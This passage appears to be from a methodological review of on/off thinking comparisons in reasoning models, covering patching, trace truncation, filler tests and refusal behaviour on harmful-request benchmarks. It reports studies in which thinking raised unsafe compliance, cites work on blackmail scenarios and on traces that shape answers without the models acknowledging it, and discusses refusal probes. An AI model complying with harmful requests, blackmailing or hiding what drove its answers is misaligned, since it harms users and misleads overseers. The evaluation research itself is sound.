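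Senthil Kumar also scored how relevant each trace was to its constraint, using a small model trained to rank search results. Relevance had almost no correlation with success on Planning constraints (r ≈ 0.02). In one example, Qwen3-4B had to write a staff evaluation form with the letter "i" fewer than six times. It checked the headings letter by letter in the trace and ended its answer with a note that the count was five, when it was actually 69. Senthil Kumar calls this an execution gap, since the model addressed the rule in the trace but broke it in the answer. The relevance scores are a rough measure. For Precision constraints, their correlation with success was slightly negative (−0.05) using the ranking model but positive (0.21) using a simpler measure of text similarity.

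### Why matching on length doesn't isolate a cause

Longer answers have more chances to include a stray comma, so thinking might reduce compliance with Precision constraints simply by making answers longer. To examine this, Senthil Kumar kept only pairs whose thinking and non-thinking answers had similar word counts.

| Allowed difference in length | Pairs kept | Planning | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
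| Any | 100% | +5.3 | −8.5 |
| 30% | 58% | +4.5 | −1.6 |
| 20% | 43% | +3.6 | −1.8 |
| 10% | 24% | +4.7 | −2.3 |

The Precision penalty shrank from 8.5 points to about 2. It is tempting to conclude that length causes three quarters of the penalty, but matching can't establish this. The length of the thinking answer is itself a result of thinking, so the matched pairs are those in which thinking happened to leave the length alone. In symbols, the matched figure is

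$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,Y_{on} - Y_{off} \,\big|\, L_{on} \approx L_{off}\,\big]$$

where *Y* is 1 if the answer meets the constraint and *L* is its length. This is the effect of thinking on an unusual subset of cases. It is not the effect thinking would have on all cases if something held the length fixed.

A third factor could produce the same numbers. On some prompts, the model might become confused in its trace, making the answer both longer and wrong. Matching would remove those prompts and shrink the penalty, even if the extra length did no harm. Unclosed traces are an extreme case because they greatly lengthen the graded text and almost always fail a Precision constraint. Matching would remove nearly all of them.

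The penalty on Precision constraints is concentrated in the pairs left out of the matched set. At the 20 percent limit, all three groups of constraints kept similar shares of their pairs, so the excluded Precision pairs must have lost about 14 points on average. The matched set also gives more weight to Qwen3-14B, which had the smallest drop in overall pass rate and kept 49 percent of its pairs, than to Qwen3-1.7B, which had the largest drop and kept 36 percent. Senthil Kumar therefore calls the analysis a robustness check, not a causal estimate.

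Grouping prompts by the length of the non-thinking answer avoids the problem, because turning thinking on can't change an answer the model wrote without it. Senthil Kumar also did this, and Planning still improved and Precision still declined in most length groups. So the split isn't limited to prompts that call for long answers. To estimate how much of the penalty comes from length, a researcher would have to control length directly, for example by giving both modes the same word limit on prompts whose own constraints don't concern length.

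### Patching the prompt

The study's last experiment used activation patching to test whether the model's internal state at the end of the prompt already determines the flips. For each constraint that flipped, Senthil Kumar saved the activations from the prompt of the passing run, copied one layer's attention or feed-forward output into the failing run, and let the model write a new answer. A patch counted as restoring the constraint if the new answer met it.

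| Share of patches that restored the constraint (%) | Planning | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23 | 32 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40 | 58 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 | 38 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 | 43 |

Senthil Kumar concludes that the prompt's activations more often contain the information needed for Precision constraints, while the gains on Planning may depend more on what the model computes during the trace. This interpretation is very doubtful because of how the patches are aligned with the prompts.

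The patches matched tokens by position from the start of the prompt and stopped at the end of the shorter prompt. In the original Qwen3 template, the shorter prompt is the thinking prompt, and the non-thinking prompt is identical except for an empty thinking block added at the end. The patches therefore never reached that block. They covered only positions where the activations are the same in both modes apart from rounding, so they could not transfer any information about the mode.

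If so, something other than the patch must have restored the constraints. One possible cause is rounding, because the runs used BF16 and greedy decoding. Another is a difference between the patching runs and the original ones, such as the token limit. Either could have changed the answer when the model was rerun, even without the patch.

The results fit this explanation. The restoration rate was almost the same for attention and feed-forward outputs, and the gap between Precision and Planning changed little from early to late layers. In Qwen3-4B, patching either kind of output restored 40.0 percent of Planning flips, as did replacing a layer's complete output. When at least one patch restored a constraint, about 77 percent of all patches did. The outcomes varied so little with what the researcher replaced that they probably didn't depend on the replacement.

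The gap between the two groups also has a simple alternative explanation. The 59 Planning cases had failed with thinking off, so the model wrote the new answers without thinking. The 156 Precision cases had failed with thinking on, so it wrote a new trace each time. A long trace is more easily changed by rounding, and a new trace gives the model another chance to succeed. Senthil Kumar acknowledges that the two groups fail in different ways and are not a head-to-head comparison, but the difference in thinking mode could account for the entire gap.

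The patching experiment lacks a control to show how much of the restoration comes from the patch. The researcher would rerun each failing case in the same software, either with no patch or with the run's own activations copied back into it, and count how many constraints are restored. Only restoration above that rate can come from the patch. A patch meant to transfer the mode would also have to involve the empty block or tokens after it, like the patches on answer tokens described earlier.

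### A reporting checklist

A report of an on/off comparison should include:

1. The exact checkpoint, the version of the chat template and one rendered prompt from each mode.
2. The number format, serving software, hardware and batch size.
3. All sampling settings for each mode, with a reason for any difference, and the number of answers per prompt.
4. The token limit, and how many outputs reached it in each mode.
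5. The rule for extracting answers, including what happens to an unclosed trace, and the number of missing answers.
6. The rates of visible reasoning in the non-thinking answers.
7. For each model, the number of prompts that passed in both modes, failed in both, were helped and were hurt.
8. The flip rate between repeated runs in the same mode.
9. A paired test or confidence interval, chosen in advance, with a correction for the number of comparisons.
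10. Which groupings of the data the researcher chose after seeing the results, and how they performed on new models or prompts.
11. The result for every prompt in every run, so that others can repeat the analysis.

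## Cutting, capping and replacing the trace: what these tests add

An on/off comparison measures a model with no trace and with a complete one. If the answers differ, the comparison can't show whether the change came after 100 tokens or 3,000, or what in the trace caused it. Researchers test this by keeping the weights fixed and varying the length or content of the trace. They make these changes before the model writes its answer, so the changes can affect the answer, unlike deleting the trace afterward.

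### Four ways to change a trace

Let *x* be the question and *r* the trace the model would write if nothing stopped it. Under a capped budget of *B* tokens, the model thinks until it finishes or reaches the cap. If it reaches the cap, the software closes the thinking block and the model answers. A forced answer after a prefix starts from a complete trace instead. The researcher keeps only the first *t* tokens, closes the block and has the model answer:

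$$A_t \sim p_\theta(a \mid x,\, r_{\le t},\, \text{close})$$

*ESTAR* (2026) calls this a forced early stop. At *t* = 0 the block is empty, and at the full length the result is the model's ordinary answer. Averaged over many traces, a cap of 128 tokens and a cut after 128 tokens should give the same result if the closing text is the same, because the cut can't affect the tokens before it. With prefixes, all the cuts come from one trace, so the researcher can see where a particular answer changes.

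The other two tests change the trace's content. The filler test replaces the trace with text of equal length that is unrelated to the question, to check whether extra tokens help by themselves. The substituted-reasoning test puts other relevant text in the thinking block. For example, *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) plants a hint in the thinking block of Qwen3-8B and two larger models, and *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) gives one model part of another model's trace.

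### How thinking changes the reading of "some"

If someone says "Some boys play", listeners usually conclude that not all of them do, although the sentence would strictly be true if they all did. Linguists call this inference a scalar implicature. The pragmatic reading includes this inference, while the literal reading leaves it out. Similarly, "or" usually suggests "not both".

Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, measured how thinking affects the way a model interprets a sentence. In a typical item, a speaker says "Some teenagers criticize Guy", and the model must say whether it would conclude that the speaker believes not all teenagers do. "Yes" is the pragmatic answer. The team turned Qwen3's thinking on and off with the official switch, kept the sampling settings the same in every condition, and ran each condition three times. They calculated 95 percent intervals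 by resampling whole items, with the two conditions paired.

Thinking lowered the share of pragmatic readings of "some" in Qwen3-8B by 28.2 percentage points, with an interval from 16.7 to 41.0. The share did not change steadily across capped thinking budgets.

| Qwen3-8B, change from thinking off (points) | "Some" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking capped at 128 tokens | +37.2 | +4.0 |
| Capped at 512 tokens | +5.1 | −15.2 |
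| Capped at 1,024 tokens | −21.8 | −31.3 |
| Natural length (limit of 8,192) | −28.2 | −36.4 |

A study that capped thinking at 128 tokens would have found that thinking makes the model much more likely to take "some" to mean "not all", whereas a full trace makes it less likely to.

The prefix test gave the same pattern on a larger set of 300 items. The share of pragmatic readings rose from 35.8 percent with an empty block to 52.0 percent after 128 tokens, then fell to 1.1 percent by the end. The interval for the early rise is 12.8 to 19.8 points. The title gives the team's interpretation that the model first entertains the pragmatic reading and later cancels it.

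In 67 percent of these traces, the forced answer was pragmatic after at least one early cut and the final answer was literal. Chance alone could produce a share this large, because a pragmatic answer at any of up to eight cuts was enough. If each of eight cuts had an independent 13 percent chance of producing one, about the same share of traces would qualify. The averaged curve is better evidence, since random variation wouldn't make it rise by 16 points and then fall almost to zero.

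The early rise doesn't occur in every model. In Qwen3-32B, the pragmatic share had already fallen 17 points after 128 tokens and was down 57 points by the end. Knowing where the answer changes also doesn't explain why it changes. The team had predicted that the change would follow words such as "technically", but such words came before it in only 21 percent of the Qwen3-8B traces whose answer changed. They were just as common in traces whose answer stayed the same.

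Effort settings are a poor substitute for token caps. In Qwen3.8-27B, thinking changed the reading of "some" by −23.1 points at low effort, 0.0 at medium and −16.7 at the default, which is the highest effort setting. The intervals are wide enough that chance could explain why the changes don't follow the order of the settings, but Qwen3.8's effort settings also change the system turn.

### Models that went the other way

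Of 40 open models, 30 became significantly more literal about "some", "or" or both. Four moved the other way, one shifted in only one answer format, and five showed no significant change. The team didn't correct this count for the number of tests. On the larger item sets, which they ran for only some of the models, 47 of 48 changes remained significant after correction.

In the four exceptions, the effect of thinking depended on the form of the question. "Yes" was the pragmatic answer in the original wording, so a model that says "yes" more often with thinking on will look more pragmatic even if it interprets the sentence the same way. Kou and colleagues therefore reworded the question so that "no" was the pragmatic answer. With thinking on, Magistral-Small became more pragmatic under the original wording but 52.9 points less pragmatic under the new one, so it was mostly saying "yes" more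 often. An early version of openPangu-Embedded-7B showed the same tendency. Granite-3.3 and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B became more pragmatic under both wordings, but more literal when they chose from three options that did not include "yes" or "no".

DeepSeek-V4-Pro and V4-Flash also became more pragmatic about "some", by 8.9 and 16.9 points. The team tested them only in the yes-or-no format, so a growing preference for "yes" could also explain the shift. GPT-5 was 20.6 points more literal at high effort than at minimal effort.

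The rewording also weakens the main result for Qwen3-8B. When "no" was the pragmatic answer, thinking raised that model's pragmatic share by 22.7 points, from near zero. Some of the 28.2-point drop may therefore have occurred because thinking made the model say "no" more often. The three-option format avoids this problem and still shows a drop of 34.0 points, but it asks whether "not all" follows from the sentence, which is a question about logic whose strictly correct answer is the literal one. Qwen3.5-9B gives cleaner evidence, because thinking made it more literal under both wordings of the original question.

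### Comparing the two non-thinking controls

For models without an official switch, the team forced an empty thinking block as the non-thinking condition. They also did this in Qwen3-8B, which has an official switch, so the two controls can be compared in one model. The 41 percent in the table was calculated for this report from the published changes.

| Qwen3-8B, pragmatic readings of "some" | Official switch | Experimenter's empty block |
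|---|---|---|
| Core items, without thinking | 29.5% | about 41% |
| Core items, change with thinking | −28.2 points | −39.7 points |
| Larger set of 300 items, without thinking | 38.8% | 35.8% |

On the core items, the experimenter's block makes the effect of thinking look 11.5 points larger. On the larger set, it produces slightly fewer pragmatic readings than the switch, so it would make the effect look about three points smaller. If the block itself made Qwen3-8B more pragmatic, it should do so on both sets, so the disagreement on the core items looks mostly like chance. The core set has only 26 to 33 items per word. The published percentages fit 26 items for "some", each answered three times, which would make the gap nine answers out of 78.

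The −39.7 figure also lies inside the interval for the official switch (−41.0 to −16.7), but this is a weak test of whether the two controls agree. The paper gives no interval for −39.7, and a proper test would need an interval for the paired difference between the controls. With either control, turning thinking on clearly makes the model more literal, but the core items can't establish the size of the effect to within ten points.

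The close match on 300 items is reassuring for Qwen3, whose training included empty blocks, but it is weak evidence about models trained without them. Phi-4-mini-reasoning gave an invalid answer in 11 percent of its forced-empty runs. Without thinking, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B gave the same answer to almost every item, so its apparent rise with thinking was measured from a baseline that hardly depended on the question.

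### Filler and borrowed reasoning

Turning thinking on gives the model extra tokens and relevant content at the same time. Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, separated the two, but in image generation, using models that write text in a thinking block and then draw a picture. They replaced only the text in the block and kept the image generator, its settings and the random seeds fixed.

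The main test used BAGEL-7B-MoT, a model that produces both text and images, on prompts that describe an object without naming it. A separate model scored each picture from 0 to 2. When the block was empty, the average score was 0.87.

| Text in the thinking block | Length (words) | Gain in score (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Filler: general advice about photography | 139 | −0.05 ± 0.04 |
| The model's own reasoning | 131 | +0.40 ± 0.06 |
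| One sentence from Qwen3-8B | 30 | +0.34 ± 0.05 |
| The benchmark's own description of the object | 37 | +0.64 ± 0.06 |

Filler of equal length gave no benefit. One sentence from an unrelated language model worked about as well as the generator's own reasoning (paired difference −0.04 ± 0.04 on shared prompts). An on/off comparison would have shown only the gain of 0.40, which could have come from the extra tokens, from identifying the object or from a detailed plan for the picture. Identification seems to matter most. When the block contained only the model's own name for the object, the gain was 0.33 if the name was right and 0.05 if it was wrong. The main pattern held in two other image generators.

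These findings don't carry over to language models. In one of the three systems, the generator reads only the first 77 tokens of its prompt, and cutting longer plans to that length left 272 of 286 pictures byte-for-byte identical. A language model can attend to its whole trace and use intermediate results from it. Xu and colleagues also point out that their test measures how useful the text is once it has been written, and that writing it may still have required reasoning.

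Tests of filler in language models disagree. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) found gains of up to 13 points on synthetic tasks, depending on the filler, task and model. Some fillers also made a model break its short answer format. *Think Fast* (2026) found practically no effect from filler, although repeating the question helped some models. Researchers should therefore try several kinds of filler before concluding that extra tokens make no difference.

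*Entertain, then Cancel* reports a small substitution test in which the thinking block began with one of three sentences and the model continued the trace. With ordinary thinking, Qwen3.5-9B gave pragmatic readings of "some" 1.3 percent of the time. The share rose to 44.9 percent after a sentence about what the speaker intends, compared with 11.5 percent after a neutral sentence and 5.1 percent after one about strict logic. The three sentences were equally long, so the difference must come from their content. The result for Qwen3-8B is much less certain, because the sentences about intention and logic gave 12.8 and 9.0 percent, a gap of about three answers.

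A trace may help the model even if it is not a correct argument. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports on models trained with damaged traces for synthetic school mathematics problems. One model, trained on traces with 30 percent of their sentences shuffled, solved 75 percent of the problems at a given difficulty, compared with 25 percent without a trace. Another, trained on traces from other problems, correctly answered 82 percent of problems of familiar kinds, although every trace it wrote was for a different problem.

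A substitution that leaves the answer unchanged is also hard to interpret. *Thought Branches* (2025) compared two ways of editing traces in scenarios where a model might blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Sentences written by hand or borrowed from elsewhere had little effect, and the model often ignored them or soon backtracked. Alternatives that the model generated at the same point had much larger effects. A sentence may therefore matter in the original trace even if replacing it by hand doesn't change the answer. A harmless rewording can also change the answer and make a sentence seem more important than it is, so *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends using a paraphrase as the baseline.

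### Forced answers and natural conclusions

An answer forced after 6,000 tokens of thinking is not equivalent to one the model gives when it finishes thinking at 6,000 tokens. Lorup (2026, *Concise-9B*) measured the difference while testing a version of Qwen3.5-9B that had learned to write shorter traces. Every 2,048 tokens, a script closed the original model's thinking block and added the start of a final answer for the model to complete.

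Lorup tested whether the new model reasoned faster or merely stopped earlier. The new model answered 930 of 1,276 hard problems correctly. The original model would have answered 866 correctly if it had been forced to answer at the same lengths, 64 fewer. But some of that difference could come from comparing finished traces with interrupted ones. To estimate how much, Lorup repeated the comparison with further traces from the original model in place of the new model's. Both sides then had the same weights, so any consistent difference had to come from the method.

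At equal length, the natural conclusions got more problems right than the forced answers in all three repetitions, by 9, 17 and 32. Only the largest difference has an interval that excludes zero (8 to 57). The average difference of 19 problems is only 1.5 percent of the set, but it accounts for about 30 percent of the new model's apparent lead.

The likely reason is that a trace usually ends when the model has reached a result, while another trace for the same problem may still be mid-calculation at that length. The earlier comparison of the stub with thinking at 700 tokens had the same flaw, more severely. Accuracy under a cap therefore doesn't show how well the model would do if it had learned to finish within that cap.

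With a tight cap, average accuracy can depend mainly on how many traces finish. If *L* is a trace's natural length, the average is

$$A(B) = P(L \le B)\,\alpha_{finished} + P(L > B)\,\alpha_{cut}$$

where each α is the accuracy of that group. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports 99.0 percent for finished traces and 31.8 percent for cut ones on GSM8K, with a limit of 512 tokens. The gap of 67 points is not the effect of cutting, because harder problems tend to have longer traces. This is another reason to report how many traces reached each cap.

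Researchers can avoid cutting traces by comparing naturally short and long ones for the same question, but then they don't control the length. When one of two Qwen3.5-9B traces for a hard problem was right and the other wrong, the shorter one was right 60 percent of the time. A trace may be long because the model got stuck, so this result doesn't show that less thinking would have helped.

Forced answers can also make it look as if the model has decided long before it stops thinking. On the hard problems, 54 percent of Qwen3.5-9B's thinking tokens came after the point from which every forced answer matched the final one. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) also found that forced answers often settle early. But a researcher can identify that point only after seeing the rest of the trace, because further thinking may still change the answer. When Lorup simulated stopping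 as soon as three forced answers in a row agreed, accuracy fell by 9.2 points.

### Unfinished thoughts and closing phrases

A trace cut in the middle of a thought is an unusual input. One published prompt from *Entertain, then Cancel* is about whether "Some elephants are mammals" is a good way to describe the facts. The trace reaches the answer yes, but is later cut off right after "But wait, maybe the answer is No". The model then answers yes, and it is hard to know whether that answer reflects the earlier conclusion or the way the model handles an interrupted doubt.

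Sometimes the model gives no usable answer after a cut. For Qwen3.5-9B, 1,163 of 1,800 traces about "some" produced an invalid answer after at least one cut, and the team dropped them from its analysis of individual traces. The remaining 637 may not be typical. R1-Distill-Llama-8B gave invalid answers after 39 to 54 percent of short cuts, so the team left it out of the published prefix curves.

The model may also keep reasoning after the cut. *OS-Pruner* (2026) reports that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B made up for a very early cut by reasoning in its answer, while GPT-OSS-20B gave only the final answer when told to. Capped runs therefore need the same check for visible reasoning as non-thinking runs.

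The text that closes the block can also affect the answer. Qwen3's standard closing phrase includes the words "the limited time by the user" and a statement that the model must answer now. A capped run with this phrase therefore differs from a natural one in both the amount of thinking and the mention of limited time. This is especially a problem in a study of "some", because people under time pressure chose the literal reading more often in several experiments.

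With a cap of 1,024 tokens, the phrase made little difference. The change for "some" was −21.8 points with the phrase and −24.4 with only a closing tag. The phrase could matter more at 128 tokens, where the cut interrupts more traces and leaves less reasoning before it. The early rise was 37.2 points with the phrase on the core items and 16.2 points with only a closing tag on the larger set. Because the items also differ, these figures don't isolate the phrase's contribution, but the rise occurs without it too.

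A researcher can measure the phrase's effect by running each cap twice, once with the phrase and once with only a closing tag. The researcher can also add the phrase to an otherwise empty thinking block. If this changes the answers, the phrase affects them even when there is no reasoning to cut short.

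## What on/off differences show about internal reasoning

An on/off comparison measures how much a model's answers change with the thinking setting. Researchers often want to use it to settle other questions, such as whether the reasoning in the trace produced the answer, or whether the model reasons at all without a trace. Those questions are harder to settle because the setting can change an answer in more than one way.

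### Two routes from the setting to the answer

Switching thinking on or off can change a model's answer in two ways. It changes the trace that the model can attend to while answering, and it also affects the answer directly. In Qwen3, a few attention heads attend to the empty thinking block throughout the answer. Training has also led the model to differ between modes in how long its answers are, how it lays them out and how readily it refuses. These differences could appear even if the traces had no effect on the answers.

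The on/off comparison measures the total effect of both routes. A third condition can partly separate them. Let *f*(*r*) be the average score of the answers a model gives to question *x* after trace *r*, and let $u_r$ be filler of the same length. Then

$$\sum_r p(r \mid x) f(r) - f(\varnothing) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\big[f(r) - f(u_r)\big] + \sum_r p(r \mid x)\big[f(u_r) - f(\varnothing)\big]$$

The first sum on the right is what the trace's content adds over filler. The second is the effect of the extra tokens and of any learned behavior tied to a full or an empty block. The two sums can have opposite signs, so a small total may come from two large effects that mostly cancel. The split is only approximate, because filler is unlike the traces the model was trained on. The original Qwen3 template can't separate the mode signal from the missing trace, because the same empty block signals the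 mode and takes the place of the trace.

### Shared weights and separate training examples

Using one set of weights rules out differences between models, but the same weights can still behave differently after different prompts. A model can learn to refuse more often after an empty thinking block, just as it learns to answer French questions in French. If Qwen's separate set of non-thinking training examples contained more refusals of harmful requests, those examples might make the model safer with thinking off, whatever its reasoning traces contain. Someone without the training data can't rule this out.

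Training examples and objectives can considerably change the safety of a model that doesn't write a separate reasoning trace. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested one such model, the Instruct version of OLMo 3 7B, after each stage of its training. On AILuminate, a benchmark of harmful requests, the share of unsafe answers rose from 4.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning to 8.9 percent after preference training and 9.8 percent after reinforcement learning.

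### "Thinking changed the result, so the trace's content did it"

The same study compared thinking on and off in four Qwen3 models, each with the same weights in both modes. Latif and colleagues used 1,636 harmful requests from AILuminate and a second benchmark, SORRY-Bench. Each model gave one greedy answer per request in each mode, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the answer gave substantive help with the request.

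| | Unsafe answers, thinking off (%) | Unsafe answers, thinking on (%) | Paired difference (points) | p | Difference if unsafe traces also count (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 47.1 | 52.8 | +6.2 | < 0.001 | +10.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.7 | 40.8 | +9.2 | < 0.001 | +13.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.4 | 18.9 | +3.2 | < 0.001 | +6.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.3 | 20.0 | +1.7 | 0.0535 | +5.2 |

Between 10 and 31 thinking runs per model never closed their trace and so gave no answer to judge. The team left these out instead of counting them as refusals, and the paired differences use only requests that the model answered in both modes. The missing answers can't explain the result, because even if all of them counted as safe, the unsafe rate would still rise at every size, by 4.8, 8.8, 2.2 and 1.6 points.

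The rise in the 8B model is not significant at the 0.05 threshold, though its bootstrap interval (0.06 to 3.44 points) just excludes zero. It would be weak evidence on its own, but it is in the same direction as the three clear results.

The last column is less suitable for comparing the modes because it counts a response as unsafe if either the trace or the answer is unsafe, and only the thinking runs have a trace. A thinking run can therefore count as unsafe even when its answer is safe. The column is still a reasonable measure of what a user of an open model can read.

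Other judges gave much larger differences. SORRY-Bench's own judge, for example, scored Qwen3-8B's compliance at 37.1 percent with thinking off and 58.6 percent with it on. In a related test with reworded requests, this judge scored the raw response for most kinds of rewording. If it also scored raw responses here, harmful text in the reasoning traces could account for part of the difference.

The results are fairly good evidence that turning thinking on made these small models give more unsafe answers under the conditions tested, but they don't show why. The trace may lead the model to solve a task it should refuse, an explanation that Latif and colleagues consider plausible but don't claim to have demonstrated. Training for non-thinking mode may instead have taught the models to refuse more firmly. Greedy decoding, which Qwen advises against in thinking mode, could also have contributed.

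To attribute the rise to the trace's content, a researcher would have to change that content while keeping the thinking block full. One test would replace the trace with filler. Another would swap traces between a run that refused a request and a run that complied with the same request. If the answers switched along with the traces, the content would cause at least part of the effect.

### "Thinking changed little, so the trace is decoration"

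In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found that thinking usually doesn't change whether a model refuses or complies. They tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B on 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones, many of which sound harmful. For each prompt they sampled 32 responses with the full reasoning trace and 32 with a thinking budget of zero. Four classifiers labelled each response as a refusal or not, and the prompt received the majority label.

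Between 70 and 97 percent of prompts kept the same label with thinking on and off, depending on the model and the prompt set. No model improved on both sets. Thinking tended to make Qwen3-8B, Olmo and Phi-4 comply more, whether or not the prompt was harmful, and made GPT-OSS refuse more.

The 70 to 97 percent agreement is less striking given the models' overall refusal rates. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B complied with 87 percent of the harmful prompts and refused 6 percent of the harmless ones. Two unrelated sets of labels with these rates would agree on 77 percent of the harmful prompts and 89 percent of the harmless ones by chance. Majority labels can also stay the same when behavior changes, since a prompt whose refusal rate rises from 5 to 45 percent is still labeled "comply". Ri and colleagues therefore tried more lenient measures, which mostly confirmed that thinking doesn't improve responses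 to both harmful and harmless prompts, but these measures don't show how often thinking matters for a single prompt.

The zero-budget control also differs between models. Ri and colleagues don't mention an official switch for turning thinking off, and Olmo-3-7B-Think doesn't have one, so its no-thinking answers come from a format it wasn't trained to use.

These results are compatible with the rise in unsafe answers in the other safety study, because the share of unsafe answers can rise slightly while most individual labels stay the same. For Qwen3-8B, the width of Latif and colleagues' interval implies that about 200 of 1,626 answers changed label, with roughly 110 becoming unsafe and 85 becoming safe. About 88 percent therefore kept the same label, which is within the range that Ri and colleagues found.

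The effect for Qwen3-8B is also in the same direction. Unlike the fixed-weight study, the results on harmless prompts show that thinking makes the model more willing to comply in general. Its unsafe rate could rise for that reason even if it recognises harmful requests equally well in both modes. The absolute rates aren't comparable, because Ri and colleagues deliberately chose harmful prompts that these models often fail to refuse.

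Two further tests look inside the trace. For the truncation test, the team generated eight traces per prompt and cut each at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent of its length. It then sampled eight final responses from every cut. If *q* is the share of refusals among the eight, the measure is the average of

$$4q(1-q)$$

which is 0 when all the responses agree and 1 when they split evenly. It was already below 0.2 at the first cut and fell further after that. A value of 0.19 corresponds to a 95-to-5 split, so a short piece of trace usually leaves little doubt about how the model would answer at that point.

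But this measure only compares responses from the same cut. If all eight responses were refusals after 20 percent of the trace and all eight were compliant after the full trace, the value would be zero both times, even though thinking had reversed the outcome. So low values can't show that the rest of the trace has no effect.

The second test compares final responses before and after the reasoning changes stance. Three language models labelled every sentence in four traces for each of 500 prompts as leaning toward refusal, toward compliance or neither. Only 15 to 34 percent of traces changed direction at least once. For each change, the researchers cut the trace before and after the passage with the new stance and sampled 100 final responses from each cut. Between 71 and 92 percent of the changes had no statistically significant effect on the refusal rate, and about three quarters of the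 changes occurred when at least 95 percent of the responses already agreed. The significant effects were nearly always in the direction the text suggested.

This is better evidence that much of the apparent deliberation about refusing doesn't affect the result, though it also shows that some of it does. To conclude that reasoning traces have no effect on answers, a researcher would need to alter the traces and find that the answers stay the same. They would also need to compare how often answers change between modes with how often they change between repeated runs in one mode. Average scores can be equal with thinking on and off because gains and losses cancel, because scores are near the ceiling, or because the model reasons in its answer when thinking is off.

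### Predictable early and decided early

Ri and colleagues also found that they could often predict a refusal before the model had written any visible reasoning. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads hidden states, on the final-layer state of the trace's first token. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen refusal higher than a randomly chosen compliance. Hidden states predicted refusal only weakly through most of the prompt, but their predictive power rose sharply near its end.

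An outcome is predictable at a given point if an observer can usually guess it from the information available then, but it is decided only if later reasoning could no longer change it. A teacher may predict from last year's marks which students will pass an exam, but the students still have to work out the answers. Similarly, the probe may detect that a prompt looks dangerous, which often leads to a refusal, before the model has decided whether to refuse.

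The probe may also use features that have little to do with a decision. The harmless prompts came from several datasets with very different refusal rates. GPT-OSS-20B refused 58 percent of the OR-Bench prompts and 3 percent of the CoCoNot prompts. A probe that detected which dataset a prompt came from could therefore predict many of the labels. The team checked that the text of the first trace token predicted little or nothing by itself, but the probe could still be using clues in the prompt. Training a classifier on the prompt's words and testing the probe within one dataset would be stronger controls.

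The same paper contains good evidence that the outcome is not fixed when the model finishes reading the prompt. One defence it tests starts the trace with the words "Let's think about safety first". With the user prompts unchanged, this opening lowered the share of harmful prompts Olmo complied with from 70.6 to 30.7 percent, and raised the share of harmless prompts it refused from 21.2 to 49.1 percent.

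To show that an outcome was decided at the first token, a researcher would have to vary the reasoning that follows and find that the outcome stays the same. Changing the hidden state along the probe's direction would also be useful, because it would show whether the model uses the information the probe detects.

### "Thinking is off, so the model isn't reasoning"

Every answer token passes through all of the model's layers, so the model can combine facts or do some arithmetic before it writes a word. Turning thinking off removes the separate trace, but the model can still do this internal computation and reason in the visible answer. Two recent studies of hidden states are relevant, but neither isolates unwritten reasoning.

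Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, measured how much the hidden states change from each generated token to the next. Their measure, StALT, is

$$\text{StALT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\sum_{\ell} W_{t\ell}\,\lVert h_t^{\ell} - h_{t-1}^{\ell}\rVert$$

where $h_t^{\ell}$ is the hidden state of token *t* at layer ℓ. The weights $W_{t\ell}$ add up to one for each token and favour the layers that transform that token most. The researchers compared Qwen3-4B with thinking on, the same model with thinking off, and Qwen3-4B-Base, the version before reasoning training.

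The effect of thinking on StALT depended on the task. On mathematics problems with whole-number answers, StALT was lowest in the base model, higher with thinking off and highest with thinking on. On GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science test, StALT was highest with thinking off. Turning thinking on lowered it to about the base model's level, even though accuracy rose substantially and the output nearly tripled in length.

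Furuya and Tanimura suggest that the non-thinking answers compress the reasoning into fewer tokens, while a long trace also includes tokens used to recall facts or compare options, which lower the average. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. StALT is an average per token, so the total change over the whole output was probably larger with thinking on.

The GPQA result also isn't evidence of silent reasoning. The prompts for both tests asked the model to work step by step, so the non-thinking answers probably contained visible reasoning. The wording also differs between the modes, and the researchers didn't control for this by using fixed text.

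StALT correlates with success on some tasks. On MATH-500, it distinguished Qwen3-4B's correct answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.69. Token count did slightly better, at 0.71, since shorter outputs were more often correct. On GPQA-Diamond, StALT did better than token count, at 0.70 against 0.66. Because this is a correlation, a higher StALT in one mode doesn't by itself mean that the model reasoned more.

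The second study, *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), gives a reason for caution about probes. It uses "reasoning mode" to mean deduction, induction or inference to the best explanation, not the thinking setting. The team ran Qwen3-14B with thinking off on 250 questions of each type, and a linear probe on the last prompt token identified the type with 100 percent accuracy.

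But each type came from a different dataset, so the probe could succeed by recognising the dataset's format or vocabulary. When Sahoo and colleagues removed everything a linear model could predict from the dataset, the number of answer options and the response length, the probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5 percent, where chance is 33.3 percent.

The title claims more than this control supports. Dataset and reasoning type are the same label here, so removing all linear information about the dataset also removes all linear information about the type. The probe would have fallen to chance even if the model represented deduction and induction very differently. The study does show that the probe's original 100 percent accuracy is not evidence for separate kinds of reasoning. Testing for them would require questions that share a format and subject but need different kinds of inference.

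This experiment also asked the model to "think step by step", so its answers contained written reasoning even with thinking off. The team compared these answers with descriptions of the three types and found a match in 42.5 percent of cases, against 33.3 percent expected by chance. This result is about the style of the written reasoning and doesn't show what the model can do without it.

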